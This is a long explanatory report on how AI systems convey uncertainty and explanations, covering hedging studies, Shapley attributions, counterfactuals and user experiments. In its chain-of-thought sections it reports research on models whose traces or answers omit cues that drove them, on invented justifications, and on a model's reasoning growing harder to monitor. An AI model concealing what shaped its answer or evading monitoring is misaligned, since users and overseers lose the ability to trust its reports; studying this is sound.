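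Few people are likely to do this sum. Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, had 288 people decide on eight loan requests each, most of them with AI advice. When the AI displayed high confidence, participants followed it more and reported less mental effort. Relying on the confidence figure is a sensible way to save effort if the figure is right, but it can lead to bad decisions if the model is overconfident. Participants nonetheless ranked the AI's recommendation, confidence and accuracy as the least important information on the screen, behind the loan's details and the explanation, so the figure seems to influence people more than they realise.

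Percentages can also look more exact than they are. Ulmer and colleagues note that listeners take round numbers as approximations but assume that a figure such as 52% has been measured. A model's stated confidence can move by several points when a designer rewords the prompt, so it is fairer to show "about 80%" than "83%". Users who struggle with numbers may misread either. If a long answer has only a single percentage, the user can't tell from it which part to check.

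### Hedging words

Expressing uncertainty in words fits naturally into a conversation and changes people's behaviour. In an early large experiment, Kim, Liao and colleagues (*I'm Not Sure, But*, 2024) had 404 people answer medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but...", participants had less confidence in the system, agreed with it less and answered more questions correctly. The same doubt stated impersonally had a weaker effect.

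Users have to turn a phrase such as "pretty sure" into a rough probability, and small changes in wording greatly change the result. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on answers introduced by "I'm not sure, maybe it's" 4% of the time, compared with 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% for "I'm fairly sure it's" and 92% for "I'm quite sure it's". The percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 judgements per phrase, but the 40-point gap between "pretty sure" and "quite sure" is unlikely to be due to chance.

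Hedges can work well when they match the model's actual confidence. Steyvers and colleagues simulated this by keeping only the ratings from their second experiment where the wording happened to match the model's internal probability, with "I am not sure" for low values and "I am sure" for high ones. In these ratings, people's estimates were better calibrated and separated right answers from wrong ones more clearly.

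Their decisions didn't improve, however. Participants in the multiple-choice experiments chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. They could tell that an answer was doubtful but didn't know the subject well enough to find a better one. In terms of the earlier formula, a hedge can help people suspect the answers that are more likely to be wrong, but recovering from an error also requires knowledge or a way to look things up, and participants were given neither.

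### When "very likely" means something else

Errors can arise both when the model turns some internal state into a hedging word and when the reader turns that word into a belief about how likely the answer is to be right.

The second step is unreliable even between people. Ulmer and colleagues report that people use and understand "possible" to mean anything from a 17% to an 89% chance, with an average of 42%. People also took "possible" to mean a higher chance when it referred to deafness than when it referred to insomnia, although the two conditions were equally common. A chatbot that uses "possibly" for both a mild and a grave diagnosis will therefore lead people to think the grave one is more likely.

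In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) used older psychological studies to compile the probabilities that people attach to 115 phrases. They then had GPT-4o answer science questions using such phrases. For each phrase, they fitted the value that best predicted whether the answers containing it were right.

| Phrase | What people take it to mean | Value fitted to GPT-4o's answers |
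|---|---|---|
| almost certain | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| very likely | 0.85 | 0.36 |
| I think | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| sure | 0.83 | 0.84 |

The fit suggests that this model's answers are slightly more likely to be right when it says "I think" than when it says "almost certain", and that its "very likely" answers are wrong more often than right. On school mathematics problems, interpreting GPT-4o's hedges with the values people assign to them gave an AUROC of 0.41, which is worse than ignoring the hedges.

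The individual values may be unreliable. The fit gave "likely" a value of exactly zero, and gave "very likely", "can" and "reasonable to assume" the same value to three decimal places, which suggests that it had few examples of each. The values also come from one model and one set of questions. The evidence for the general mismatch is stronger than the evidence for any single value in the table.

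Later models have a related weakness. Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, collected human ratings of thousands of hedged sentences, trained a small program to convert hedges into numbers, and compared several models' hedges with the accuracy of their answers. On NQ-Open, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-5 mini's ordinary wording had an AUROC of 0.54. Telling it to hedge when unsure raised this to 0.60, and asking it to state its confidence as a number raised it to 0.74. The stated numbers were less well calibrated than the prompted hedges (an error of 0.32, against 0.21), but poor calibration is easier to fix than a low AUROC.

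One remedy is to have a program, rather than the model, choose the wording. The program can compute a calibrated figure, pick the matching phrase from a fixed scale and print both, as in "probably (about 70%)". Medicine and intelligence analysis already have such standard scales. Including the number limits how far readers can misinterpret the phrase, which is kept to help those who are uncomfortable with numbers.

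### The same hedge in another language

A scale that works in English may fail in other languages, because languages differ in how much their speakers hedge. Rathi and colleagues asked three models 7,494 multiple-choice questions in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin, and prompted them to indicate how certain their answers were. GPT-4o's wording followed the hedging habits of each language's speakers. In Japanese, 59% of its expressions of confidence were weak, such as "I think". Strong expressions made up 42% of the total in English, 53% in German and 80% in Mandarin. Its strongly worded answers were wrong 11% of the time in English, 15% in Japanese and 18% in Mandarin.

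Readers who are used to frequent hedges discount them, so more hedging in Japanese does not necessarily make Japanese readers safer. The researchers recruited 45 bilingual people for each of French, German and Japanese and gave them 30 hard geography questions in that language and 30 in English. Participants saw how the AI's answer began and chose whether to rely on it or look the answer up. The Japanese speakers relied more on answers in Japanese than in English at every level of expressed confidence. Participants relied on 79% of strongly worded answers in Japanese, 66% in English, 62% in German and 55% in French.

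Rathi and colleagues multiply the two rates to estimate how often a strongly worded answer is both wrong and believed. For GPT-4o, this gives 0.149 × 0.789, or about 12%, in Japanese and 7.5% in English. This assumes that people believe wrong answers as readily as right ones, which is plausible for the capital of an unfamiliar country but less so in a user's own field. A developer who translates an interface has to retest its hedges with native speakers. The study has no reader data for Mandarin, which the researchers left out of that experiment because the models produced so few weak expressions in it.

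### Marking words, steps or the whole answer

A long answer can be mostly right but wrong in one sentence, so marking the doubtful part seems better than rating the whole answer. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested this in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* with 192 people in the United States, nearly all of them graduates and none in medical jobs. Each person answered eight hard yes-or-no medical questions, each accompanied by a prepared answer from GPT-4o mini. Four of these answers were right and four were wrong. Participants could follow links in the answers or search the web before deciding.

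Four groups of 48 people read the same answers but saw different displays. The first saw no uncertainty information. The second saw a bar with a single percentage for the whole answer. The third saw a diagram of the answer's main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own percentage, which the researchers call the relation level. The fourth saw individual words shaded red, with darker shades for words the model had given a lower probability.

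| Display | Agreed with the AI | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Confidence in own answer (1 to 5) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty shown | 67.4% | 82.7% | 51.7% | 4.25 | 65.7% |
| Whole answer | 65.7% | 76.6% | 55.1% | 4.09 | 61.7% |
| Reasoning steps | 66.9% | 82.0% | 51.9% | 3.96 | 64.6% |
| Words | 73.0% | 88.6% | 57.3% | 4.16 | 64.8% |

Shading uncertain words in red, intended as a warning, instead raised agreement with the AI. The increase was about six points for both right and wrong answers, so the gain and the loss cancelled out. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that word-level marks reassure people, perhaps because a few red words make the rest look safe. Some participants found the shading a useful guide to what needed checking, while others called it "visual noise". A word can also have a low probability because several synonyms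 would fit, in which case readers may end up checking something that isn't in doubt.

The diagram of reasoning steps left agreement unchanged but reduced outside checking. People clicked a link for 32% of answers, down from 56%, and searched the web for 25%, down from 34%. More people said they had based their decision on the AI's answer (74%, up from 68%). They seem to have relied on what the model marked as uncertain instead of on an independent source. This is risky because a model that is wrong about a fact may be just as wrong about which step is weak. The size of the drop in clicks is uncertain because the paper's separate analysis of right and wrong answers gives much lower click rates for the same group. Both analyses of this group show that people checked more when the AI was wrong.

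Showing a single percentage for the whole answer lowered people's confidence in their own decisions from 4.25 to 4.09, but didn't significantly change how often they agreed with the answer or checked it. The diagram lowered their confidence further, to 3.96. Lower self-confidence is an improvement when people get a third of the questions wrong, but here none of the differences in accuracy was statistically significant.

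The comparison does not isolate the effect of granularity, because each display used its own method of estimating uncertainty as well as its own graphics. The red shading might have failed because of the level of detail, the word probabilities or the colour. The researchers defend this design by arguing that real products would differ in the same ways. They also left the model's overconfidence uncorrected. More accurate uncertainty estimates might have helped people more, and a designer who has them should repeat the comparison before choosing a display.

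### General disclaimers

Users have to remember a warning like "AI can make mistakes" and work out for themselves which answers it applies to. The warning appears with both right and wrong answers, so it doesn't help them tell which are wrong. At best, it can change how much people trust the system in general.

Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, tested whether a fuller warning works better than the standard line. Of their 500 participants, 116 saw only the standard line, at the bottom of a simulated health chat. The other 384 first read a series of cards, each with a named risk, a sample conversation and the reason the AI's reply was inappropriate. Some sets of cards covered general risks and others health-specific risks, and half of the versions also explained how language models work.

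The cards reduced trust in AI for health information from 3.13 to 2.73 on a five-point scale, a moderate effect (d = −0.45), and the health-specific cards reduced it more than the general ones. Explaining how the models work made no clear difference. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, people were no more confident in deciding when to use AI with the cards (3.85) than without them (3.97), and the difference could be due to chance.

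Participants' comments suggest why. Many wrote that they should be careful and check important information, but few said what they would check or how. The cards did increase this confidence among people who already knew more about language models. The cards also shifted preferences from chatbots towards ordinary web search for medical questions and for managing a condition, but not for emotional companionship.

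The experiment measured only attitudes, so it can't show whether the cards would stop anyone from following bad advice. It also can't show whether the standard disclaimer has any effect, because every group saw it.

### Clarifying questions

Sometimes the uncertainty is about what the user wants, and a model can generate a clarifying question. The user then has to answer it and still read the recommendation as critically as she would have without the question, but people tend not to read it critically enough.

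In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people everyday tasks, such as choosing a flat or buying a smart lock, each with three firm requirements. The assistant asked half of the participants two questions about their preferences before recommending anything. Everyone then received one recommendation that met all the requirements and two that each broke one. In the lock task, for example, the assistant might ask whether buyers wanted to install the lock themselves, then recommend one that was suitable for self-installation but took two weeks to arrive, when it had to be in place within one.

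People who had answered questions spent 55 seconds reviewing each recommendation, compared with 81 seconds for those who hadn't. They accepted 60% of recommendations unchanged, compared with 46%. Their acceptance rate was higher for both sound recommendations (76% compared with 61%) and flawed ones (52% compared with 39%), so the questions made people more willing to accept recommendations but no better at choosing which ones to accept. Those who had answered questions were also more satisfied with the assistant, though they didn't report trusting it more.

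Participants were more likely to accept a recommendation with a mistake in a part the assistant had asked about (60%) than one with a mistake elsewhere (43%). This may be partly because the recommendations fit the preferences people had just given. But a lock that arrives a week late is useless to this buyer, however well it suits her otherwise. An interface that asks questions could list the user's firm requirements next to the recommendation, each with the relevant detail, so that a missed deadline is easy to see.

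### What developers tell their models to do

Developers ask their models to be honest about uncertainty, but their written rules leave most of these design choices open. OpenAI ranked the possible outcomes in the 2025 editions of its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. From best to worst, they were a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, "no answer", a "hedged wrong answer" and a "confident wrong answer". In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to be "calibrated and transparent about its own confidence and reasoning".

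OpenAI's ranking puts responses in order but doesn't show how much better one is than the next, so it can't settle when a model should hedge and when it should decline to answer. That depends on the penalty for a wrong answer, which the marking scheme proposed by Kalai and colleagues includes but the ranking doesn't. Neither the ranking nor the scheme defines "probably" in numbers, so whoever builds the product has to decide what probability the word should convey.

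### One answer at three levels of confidence

Suppose someone describes a round, itchy, scaly patch on the forearm, and a chatbot replies, "This is ringworm. Apply clotrimazole, an antifungal cream, twice a day for four weeks." Antifungal cream is a well-established treatment for ringworm, so the chatbot doesn't need to hedge that claim. But the diagnosis is uncertain, because discoid eczema can look much the same. A laboratory can check the diagnosis by examining a skin scraping for fungus.

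The versions below assume that the developer has compared the model's past diagnoses with laboratory results and knows how often they were right at each confidence level. Each version expresses doubt only about the diagnosis and states the confidence as both a word and a number. As confidence falls, checking the diagnosis changes from a fallback to the first thing the user should do.

When a diagnosis is 95% likely to be right, the system could say, "This is very probably ringworm. Diagnoses like this one are right about 95 times in 100. The treatment is clotrimazole cream, applied twice a day. If the patch hasn't improved after two weeks, it's worth asking a doctor to check that it is ringworm."

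At 70% confidence, the system could say, "This is probably ringworm (about 70%), but discoid eczema can look the same. Clotrimazole treats ringworm but not eczema, so I'd suggest showing the patch to a pharmacist before buying any. It's best to avoid steroid cream in the meantime, because it can make ringworm worse and harder to recognise."

At 40%, the answer could read: "I can't tell from this description whether you have ringworm or something else, such as eczema. Ringworm is the most likely cause, at about 40%, but that is too uncertain to choose a treatment. I suggest asking a doctor whether a skin scraping would help, since it can show whether there is fungus in the skin. I'd avoid putting steroid cream on the patch before then."

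## Producing an explanation and checking that it is true of the model

A chatbot that tells someone their rash is probably ringworm can explain why by pointing to features of the rash, linking to a medical page or describing what would have suggested eczema instead. These explanations answer different questions, and software produces them in different ways. The table lists the main kinds of explanation, with examples for a loan that the AI recommends refusing.

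| Explanation | Question it answers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | How much did each input count? | Income raised the score and debt lowered it |
| Counterfactual | What would change the answer? | With $200 a month less in debt payments, the AI would recommend approval |
| Similar examples | What happened in cases like this one? | Four of the ten most similar borrowers defaulted |
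| Cited sources | Where can I check this? | A link to the bank's lending rules |
| Rationale written after the answer | What would justify this answer? | "Debt payments are high for this income" |
| Reasoning trace, or a summary of it | What did the model write before answering? | A page of working on income, debt and the instalment |
| Arguments on both sides | What is the case for and against? | A steady job, but heavy debts |

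### Dividing a score among the inputs

A feature attribution gives each input a share of the model's result. A common way to calculate the shares uses a method that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley worked out in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings among its members. A program runs the model with every combination of inputs present or missing and records how much the result changes when each input is added. It then averages each input's changes over all the orders in which the inputs could be added.

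Suppose a loan model uses only income and debt, and gives each applicant an approval score between 0 and 1. To leave an input out, the program fills the gap with values from other applicants and averages the scores. For one applicant it gets these results:

| Inputs from the applicant | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.50 |
| Income only | 0.70 |
| Debt only | 0.40 |
| Both | 0.65 |

Income adds 0.20 if it joins first and 0.25 if it joins after debt. Debt takes away 0.10 if it joins first and 0.05 if it joins after income. The shares are the averages:

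income = (0.20 + 0.25) / 2 = +0.225

debt = (−0.10 − 0.05) / 2 = −0.075

The Shapley shares sum to 0.15, the change from 0.50 to 0.65. Shapley shares always add up to the full change in the score.

The model's score for the applicant without her debt figure is 0.70, but adding the debt share of 0.075 back to her score of 0.65 gives 0.725, so the share does not predict what would happen if that figure were removed. The method is also slow. Two inputs require four combinations, the six figures on the loan officer's screen require 64, and 30 inputs require more than a billion, so programs usually work from a sample of them. Filling gaps with other people's values can also create unrealistic applicants, such as someone with a tiny income and an enormous debt, and the model's scores for them may mean little.

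With text, an attribution usually appears as highlighted words. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) describes several ways to choose them besides Shapley's. The simplest is to delete or mask one word at a time and measure how much the model's output changes. Highlighting single words can miss important connections between phrases. In one of Sun's examples, a model checks a claim about riots in "the most populous county in the USA" against a passage that names Los Angeles County. Highlighting "USA" and "California" separately doesn't show that the model matched the description to the county, so some methods score pairs of phrases instead.

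### Finding a change that would reverse the answer

To produce a counterfactual, a program tries altered versions of the case to find the smallest change that would change the recommendation. A sensible designer rules out changes the applicant can't make, such as becoming younger. Suppose the bank approves loans at a score of 0.70 or above, and the applicant who scored 0.65 pays $900 a month towards existing debts. The program finds that she would score 0.71 if she paid $700 a month.

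The applicant can act on the counterfactual because it gives her a target, while the attribution shows only that debt counted against her. For the loan officer, the attribution is more useful for deciding what to check, because the counterfactual doesn't include income. Income moved the score three times as far as debt did, so the officer might check the payslip first, since a mistake there could matter most.

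The program has already run the model on the altered figures, so this counterfactual is certain to be true of the model. Other changes, such as a higher income, might also have brought approval, and the designer's rules determine which one the applicant hears about. The counterfactual also describes the model, not her finances. If she pays off the debt with savings she needed for the new instalments, her score will rise even though she has become more likely to default.

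A language model can also write a counterfactual, but this is a prediction about its own behaviour and can be wrong. The designer can check it by making the change it describes and running the model again.

### Past cases, sources and opposing arguments

To explain a score with similar examples, a program measures how close each stored case is to the new one and shows the closest cases with their outcomes. If four of the ten most similar borrowers defaulted, the loan officer has some evidence about the applicant that doesn't depend on the model's formula. The examples don't show how the model reached its score unless the model itself works by comparing cases. They also depend on what counts as similar. Two borrowers with the same income and debts may still differ in an important way, such as whether their work is seasonal.

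Cited sources usually come from a search. The system finds relevant passages, adds them to the model's prompt and has the model link its claims to them. A user can then check whether the source exists and supports the claim. Even if the source supports the claim, the model may have answered from what it learned in training and attached the link afterwards. To find out, a developer can change a figure in the passage and see whether the figure in the answer changes too. Highlighting is less reliable. Sun found that highlighted words can score well on standard tests of faithfulness and still be poor indicators of whether the model used the document it was given.

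A designer can produce arguments on both sides by prompting a model to write the best case for each possible answer, or by having two copies of a model argue against each other. These arguments are meant to give the user reasons for and against the recommendation that she can check before she agrees. They don't describe how the AI reached its recommendation, and the case for the wrong answer may be more convincing than the case for the right one.

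### Reasons that a language model writes

A model that writes its rationale after its answer can produce a suitable justification from the question and answer alone, without drawing on how it reached the answer. Sun also describes models that write the rationale first and base the answer on it, and others trained to produce the two together.

A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought (CoT), is the series of intermediate steps a model writes before it answers. The model generates its answer from both the question and those steps, so the steps can shape the answer. On difficult problems, the model often needs the written steps to reach the answer. But it can still use the question directly, so part of what determines the answer may never appear in the trace.

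Many researchers treat chains of thought as explanations anyway. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025), which argues against the practice, examined 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought and found that 244 presented them as a way to interpret the model. Among the medical papers, 16 of 42 did so.

### Faithful, correct and persuasive

An explanation is faithful if it reports what produced the model's answer. It is correct if its claims about the world are true, and persuasive if people believe it. People easily confuse these properties because readers who find a reason true and convincing tend to assume that the model used it.

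Suppose a patient describes a round, scaly patch, and a clinic's chatbot diagnoses ringworm and gives the shape as its reason. The developer changes "round" to "irregular", and the diagnosis changes, which shows that the shape affected it. A laboratory then finds no fungus, and a dermatologist diagnoses discoid eczema, which also forms round patches. The explanation is faithful even though the diagnosis is wrong. It could still help a doctor, because it shows that the chatbot relied on a sign the two conditions share.

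Another patient's notes include a nurse's remark that the rash looks like ringworm. The chatbot diagnoses ringworm and gives the rash's raised, scaly edge as its reason. A laboratory test finds fungus, so the diagnosis is right, and a raised edge is typical of ringworm. But when the developer deletes the nurse's remark, the chatbot diagnoses eczema, and when she deletes only the description of the edge, it still diagnoses ringworm. The explanation is medically correct but unfaithful, because the diagnosis depended on the remark and not on the edge. A doctor who reads it may count the nurse's opinion twice, and the chatbot may misdiagnose the next patient if the notes contain no such remark or a mistaken one.

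Both explanations sound convincing, and nothing in their wording would tell the doctor which is faithful. Someone has to test that on the model.

### Changing what the explanation cites

The basic test is to change an input that the explanation cites and run the model again. If a loan model supposedly refused an applicant because of a high instalment, the developer can lower the instalment and see whether the score rises.

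Sun describes two standard measures for highlighted words. Comprehensiveness is how much removing the highlighted words lowers the model's confidence in its answer. Sufficiency measures how well that confidence holds up with only those words. Suppose a model gives "ringworm" a probability of 0.90. If the probability drops to 0.30 without the highlighted words and is still 0.85 with only those words, the highlights cover most of what the model used.

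Tests that remove part of the input can miss information the model used or suggest it used information it didn't. If high debt and a short employment record are each enough for a refusal, removing either one changes nothing, even though the model used both. Deleting words also leaves broken sentences unlike anything in the training data, and the model may react to those instead of the missing information. A language model's answers also vary from run to run, so a single changed answer is weak evidence that the removed information mattered.

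A free-text reason needs a different test because a program can't delete it from the input. Testers can insert a word into the input and, if the answer changes, check whether the new explanation mentions that word. Sun reports the objection that this test only checks whether a model's outputs are consistent with one another. A model could pass without using the same internal process for its answer and its explanation.

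Testers can check a reasoning trace by interfering with its steps. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) cut traces off after each sentence and asked the model for its answer at that point. If the answer stops changing halfway through, the model has probably settled on it by then, and the remaining steps justify it after the fact. The paper adds that such reasoning isn't necessarily unfaithful, since a justification written afterwards may still give the real reason.

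### Adding a cue and looking for it in the trace

Another way to test a trace is to ask the model a question twice, the second time with a cue that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, the cue almost certainly caused the switch, so a complete account of the reasoning should mention the cue.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran this test on 12 reasoning models that anyone can download, using 498 multiple-choice questions. The cues changed the answer in 10,276 cases. A separate model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged that 69.7% of the traces in these cases relied openly on the cue. The share ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. It depended heavily on the type of cue but had little to do with the size of the model.

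| Cue pointing to a wrong answer | Traces that acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question lists this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% |

The top two cues most resemble ordinary conversation, where people often tell a chatbot what they or their doctor already think, or remind it of what it wrote earlier. The traces left out these two influences most often.

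The percentages depend heavily on the judging method. A second method, which searched for key phrases and sent only unclear cases to a panel of three models, put the overall share at 82.6%. For the professor cue it gave 97.3%, compared with Sonnet's 53.9%, probably because it counted any mention of the professor, and many traces mentioned the professor without treating the opinion as grounds for the answer. The method also affects the ranking, with Qwen3.5-27B seventh of the 12 models by Sonnet's judgements and first by the other method.

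The cues were mostly missing from the final answers, which users are more likely to read than the traces. A simple keyword count found them in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of final answers. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the cue in 93% of its traces and in none of its answers. A companion study, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), counted 10,506 cases in which a cue influenced the model. The cue appeared only in the trace in 55.4% of them, only in the answer in 0.5%, in neither in 11.8%, and in both in the remaining 32% or so.

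Young interprets this gap as suppression, which seems too strong. The prompt asked the model to select one option, and we wouldn't expect a short reply to list every influence. Either way, the user can't tell from the answer that a remark in the prompt determined it.

### Unfaithful reasoning without a planted cue

Planted cues are artificial, so in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues looked for unfaithful reasoning in questions without such cues. They wrote 4,834 pairs of the form "Is X south of Y?" and "Is Y south of X?", where one answer must be yes and the other no. They asked 15 leading models of the time each question ten times.

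One pair of questions compared the Ajay River in India with the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. Asked whether the river is south of the salt flat, Gemini 2.5 Flash reasoned that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina in the Southern, and correctly answered no. The same reasoning gives yes when the question is whether the salt flat is south of the river, but the model argued that "south of" has no practical meaning for places on different continents, and again answered no. In 200 attempts at each question, it answered no 198 times to the first and 126 times to the second. The hemisphere argument is sound, but it can't be the whole reason for the model's correct answer to the first question, because the model did not use that argument when it supported yes.

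Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair as unfaithful only if the model was right at least 50 percentage points more often on one version than on the other, and if its errors matched a general lean towards yes or no on questions of that type. GPT-4o mini had the highest rate, 13.49% of pairs. Models that reason at length had much lower rates, with 0.37% for DeepSeek R1, 0.14% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When the researchers gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a larger thinking budget, however, its rate rose slightly, because it invented grounds for an answer on some questions it had previously declined to answer.

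The researchers acknowledge another possible explanation, that changing the order of the words may change which facts a model recalls, in which case its reasoning is inconsistent but honest. However, they could partly detect the lean towards yes or no inside the model before the reasoning began, which counts against this explanation.

The low rates for reasoning models are consistent with Young's results. Arcuschin and colleagues measured how often reasoning goes wrong in this way on simple factual comparisons, whereas Young measured how often a trace leaves out an influence that has already changed the answer. A model that is rarely swayed can still leave out the cause when something does change its answer.

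### What an incomplete trace is good for

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to calling a trace unfaithful because it omits a cue. A trace compresses an enormous calculation into a few paragraphs, so it will always leave something out, but what it includes can still be true. On three small models, the cue test labelled at least 80% of traces unfaithful. When the researchers replaced those traces with an ellipsis, the answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% of cases in one, so those traces had been affecting the answers.

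They also took traces that were influenced by a cue but didn't mention it, and attached them to the original question, which did not contain the cue. The probability of the cued answer still rose. Some of the cue's influence had therefore passed through the written reasoning, perhaps in the choice of facts. A reader could have found fault with those facts without knowing about the cue.

Sampling more traces gave mixed results. With the professor cue, the chance that at least one of 16 traces mentioned it was close to 90% for one model but below 50% for the other two. With cues hidden in the question's data or formatting, extra samples made little difference on these small models. The automated judge was weak at detecting mentions. Only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. The tests that altered the traces gave similar results when the researchers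 kept only traces containing none of the cue's words.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) offers definitions that make the disagreement easier to state. A trace is sufficient if it contains enough to determine the answer, necessary if the answer depends on it, and complete if it includes everything in the prompt that affected the answer. With P for the prompt, C for the trace and A for the answer, completeness means that

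I(P; A | C) = 0

This means that someone who has read the trace would learn nothing more about the answer by reading the prompt. A trace can have one of these properties without the others. Zaman and Srivastava provide good evidence that many traces are necessary, and the cue tests provide good evidence that many are incomplete.

METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) takes a similar view. METR, which evaluates advanced AI models, asked whether reasoning traces contain enough information for developers to monitor a model in practice, and its experiments suggested that they might. It considers full faithfulness a very high bar and recommends thinking of the trace as a scratchpad that the model uses for memory and planning. If a task is too hard to do without the scratchpad, the important steps have to appear there.

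A loan officer has less to work with than a developer, because she sees one trace and can't run it again with parts removed. If she finds a mistake in it, such as an annual income read as a monthly one, she has good reason to doubt the answer. But if the trace doesn't mention the applicant's postcode, she can't conclude that the postcode played no part. To rule that out, the bank has to change the postcode and compare the results.

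Training could make traces more complete, but it is hard to tell whether the training has worked. Sun trained models to do better on one test of faithfulness and found that the gains didn't consistently carry over to others. A vendor's claim that its model gives faithful explanations therefore means little unless the vendor names the test.

### What current products show

Most users of the leading models can't read the trace. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, *Thinking*, no setting returns Claude's raw chain of thought. Developers can get a summary written by a different model, but on the newest models, including Claude Fable 5.2, it is hidden unless they request it. OpenAI also withholds the raw text and offers a summary on request, according to its *Reasoning models* as of June 2026. Google's *Gemini thinking* describes optional "thought summaries", but DeepSeek returns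 the chain of thought itself alongside the answer, according to its *Thinking Mode*. These rules apply to developers who build on the models, and the companies' own apps may show more or less.

A summary is easier to read than thousands of words of reasoning, but it can leave out even influences that the trace mentions, such as the nurse's remark. Outside researchers can't measure how often this happens without the raw text, which is why tests like Young's use open models. When Anthropic first made Claude's thinking visible, it warned that models very often base decisions on factors that their thinking doesn't discuss.

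Newer designs may put less of a model's reasoning into text that can be summarised. Fortune (2026) reported in September that part of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses a method called recurrent depth, which passes information through the same layers of the network repeatedly. This saves computing power, but some of the model's reasoning steps never appear in its chain of thought. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's, and that Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought.

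## Testing whether explanations improve decisions

A loan officer may like an explanation that is faithful to the model and still make no better decisions with it. To find out whether it helps, researchers have to compare the decisions of people who see it with those of people who don't.

### Three groups

Suppose a bank wants to know whether its AI's explanations improve loan decisions. It randomly assigns 300 loan officers to three groups of 100, and all three groups judge 20 applications. The first group works without the AI, the second sees its recommendations, and the third sees its recommendations with explanations. If the officers chose their own groups, the more careful ones might all pick explanations, and the bank would wrongly attribute the effect of their care to the explanations.

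The applications come from past loans, so the bank knows who repaid and can mark every decision right or wrong. It pays a bonus for right decisions, because officers who gain nothing from accuracy may not read the explanations. Of the 20 recommendations, 14 are right, so the bank can count how often officers follow right advice and how often they correct the AI's errors. It can also compare their scores with the 70% they would get by copying the AI every time.

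If officers score 62% alone, 71% with the recommendation and 72% with the recommendation and explanation, the recommendation adds nine points and the explanation adds one. A vendor who compares only the first and last figures can advertise a ten-point gain from "explainable AI".

Cohen and colleagues asked 27 master's students to choose the missing picture in a grid of shapes. The students answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, then saw an explanation, and could change their answer each time. Their accuracy was 37.0% alone, 49.8% after the AI's answer and 48.8% after the explanation. If we compared only the first and last scores, the explanation would appear to have raised accuracy by almost 12 points, although accuracy fell by a point when it appeared. Confidence rose only after the explanation, from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale. Some students may have stuck to an answer they had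 just given, so it is better to test advice with and without explanations on separate groups.

These experiments need plenty of AI errors. An AI that is right 95% of the time would make about one error in 20 applications, too few to show which participants catch them. Researchers therefore tend to choose cases on which the AI is wrong a quarter to half of the time. People may become warier of such an AI than of a good commercial product, so the size of an effect may be different in everyday use.

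### The average across earlier experiments

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined 33 studies from 27 articles. People who had a recommendation with an explanation did better than people without AI by 0.52 standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's scores vary. They did better than people who had only the recommendation by 0.09 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16).

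In the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues, for example, the standard deviation of participants' accuracy was 11.5 percentage points. With that spread, an average effect of 0.52 is about six percentage points, and one of 0.09 is about one. The two averages come from partly different studies, so subtracting one from the other gives only a rough estimate of the recommendation's contribution, but the recommendation clearly contributes most of the gain.

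Even the one point may be an overestimate. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, which was higher if, for example, the researchers hadn't said how they assigned people to groups or had dropped more than a tenth of them from the analysis. The advantage over a recommendation alone was 0.28 in high-risk studies and 0.05 in low-risk ones. The low-risk figure was not statistically significant (interval −0.04 to 0.14), so a small benefit is still possible, but a large average benefit is unlikely. The advantage over having no AI didn't shrink in this way, and was 0.62 in the low-risk studies.

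Explanations could have an average effect near zero because they help a lot in some settings and do harm in others. Haag found some sign of this, but five of the 68 comparisons accounted for most of the variation beyond chance, and removing them left the average almost unchanged at 0.10. The effect was 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for similar examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals, but these differences could be due to chance.

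Small gains in accuracy can also come from larger changes that partly cancel out. In 2021, Bansal, Wu and colleagues published *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?*, an influential experiment on whether explanations help people and AI do better together. According to Mishra and colleagues, it found that explanations made people accept more of the AI's advice, whether it was right or wrong. A bank that looked only at overall accuracy could miss that people were accepting more wrong advice as well as more right advice.

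Haag's averages cover explanations made by the older methods, for tasks with a fixed set of answers. They leave out explanations shown after a decision to help people with the next one. Some of the groups that got recommendations without explanations also saw a confidence score, which may have narrowed the gap between the groups a little. A language model's written reasons are a different kind of explanation and could in principle do better.

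### Reasons written by a language model

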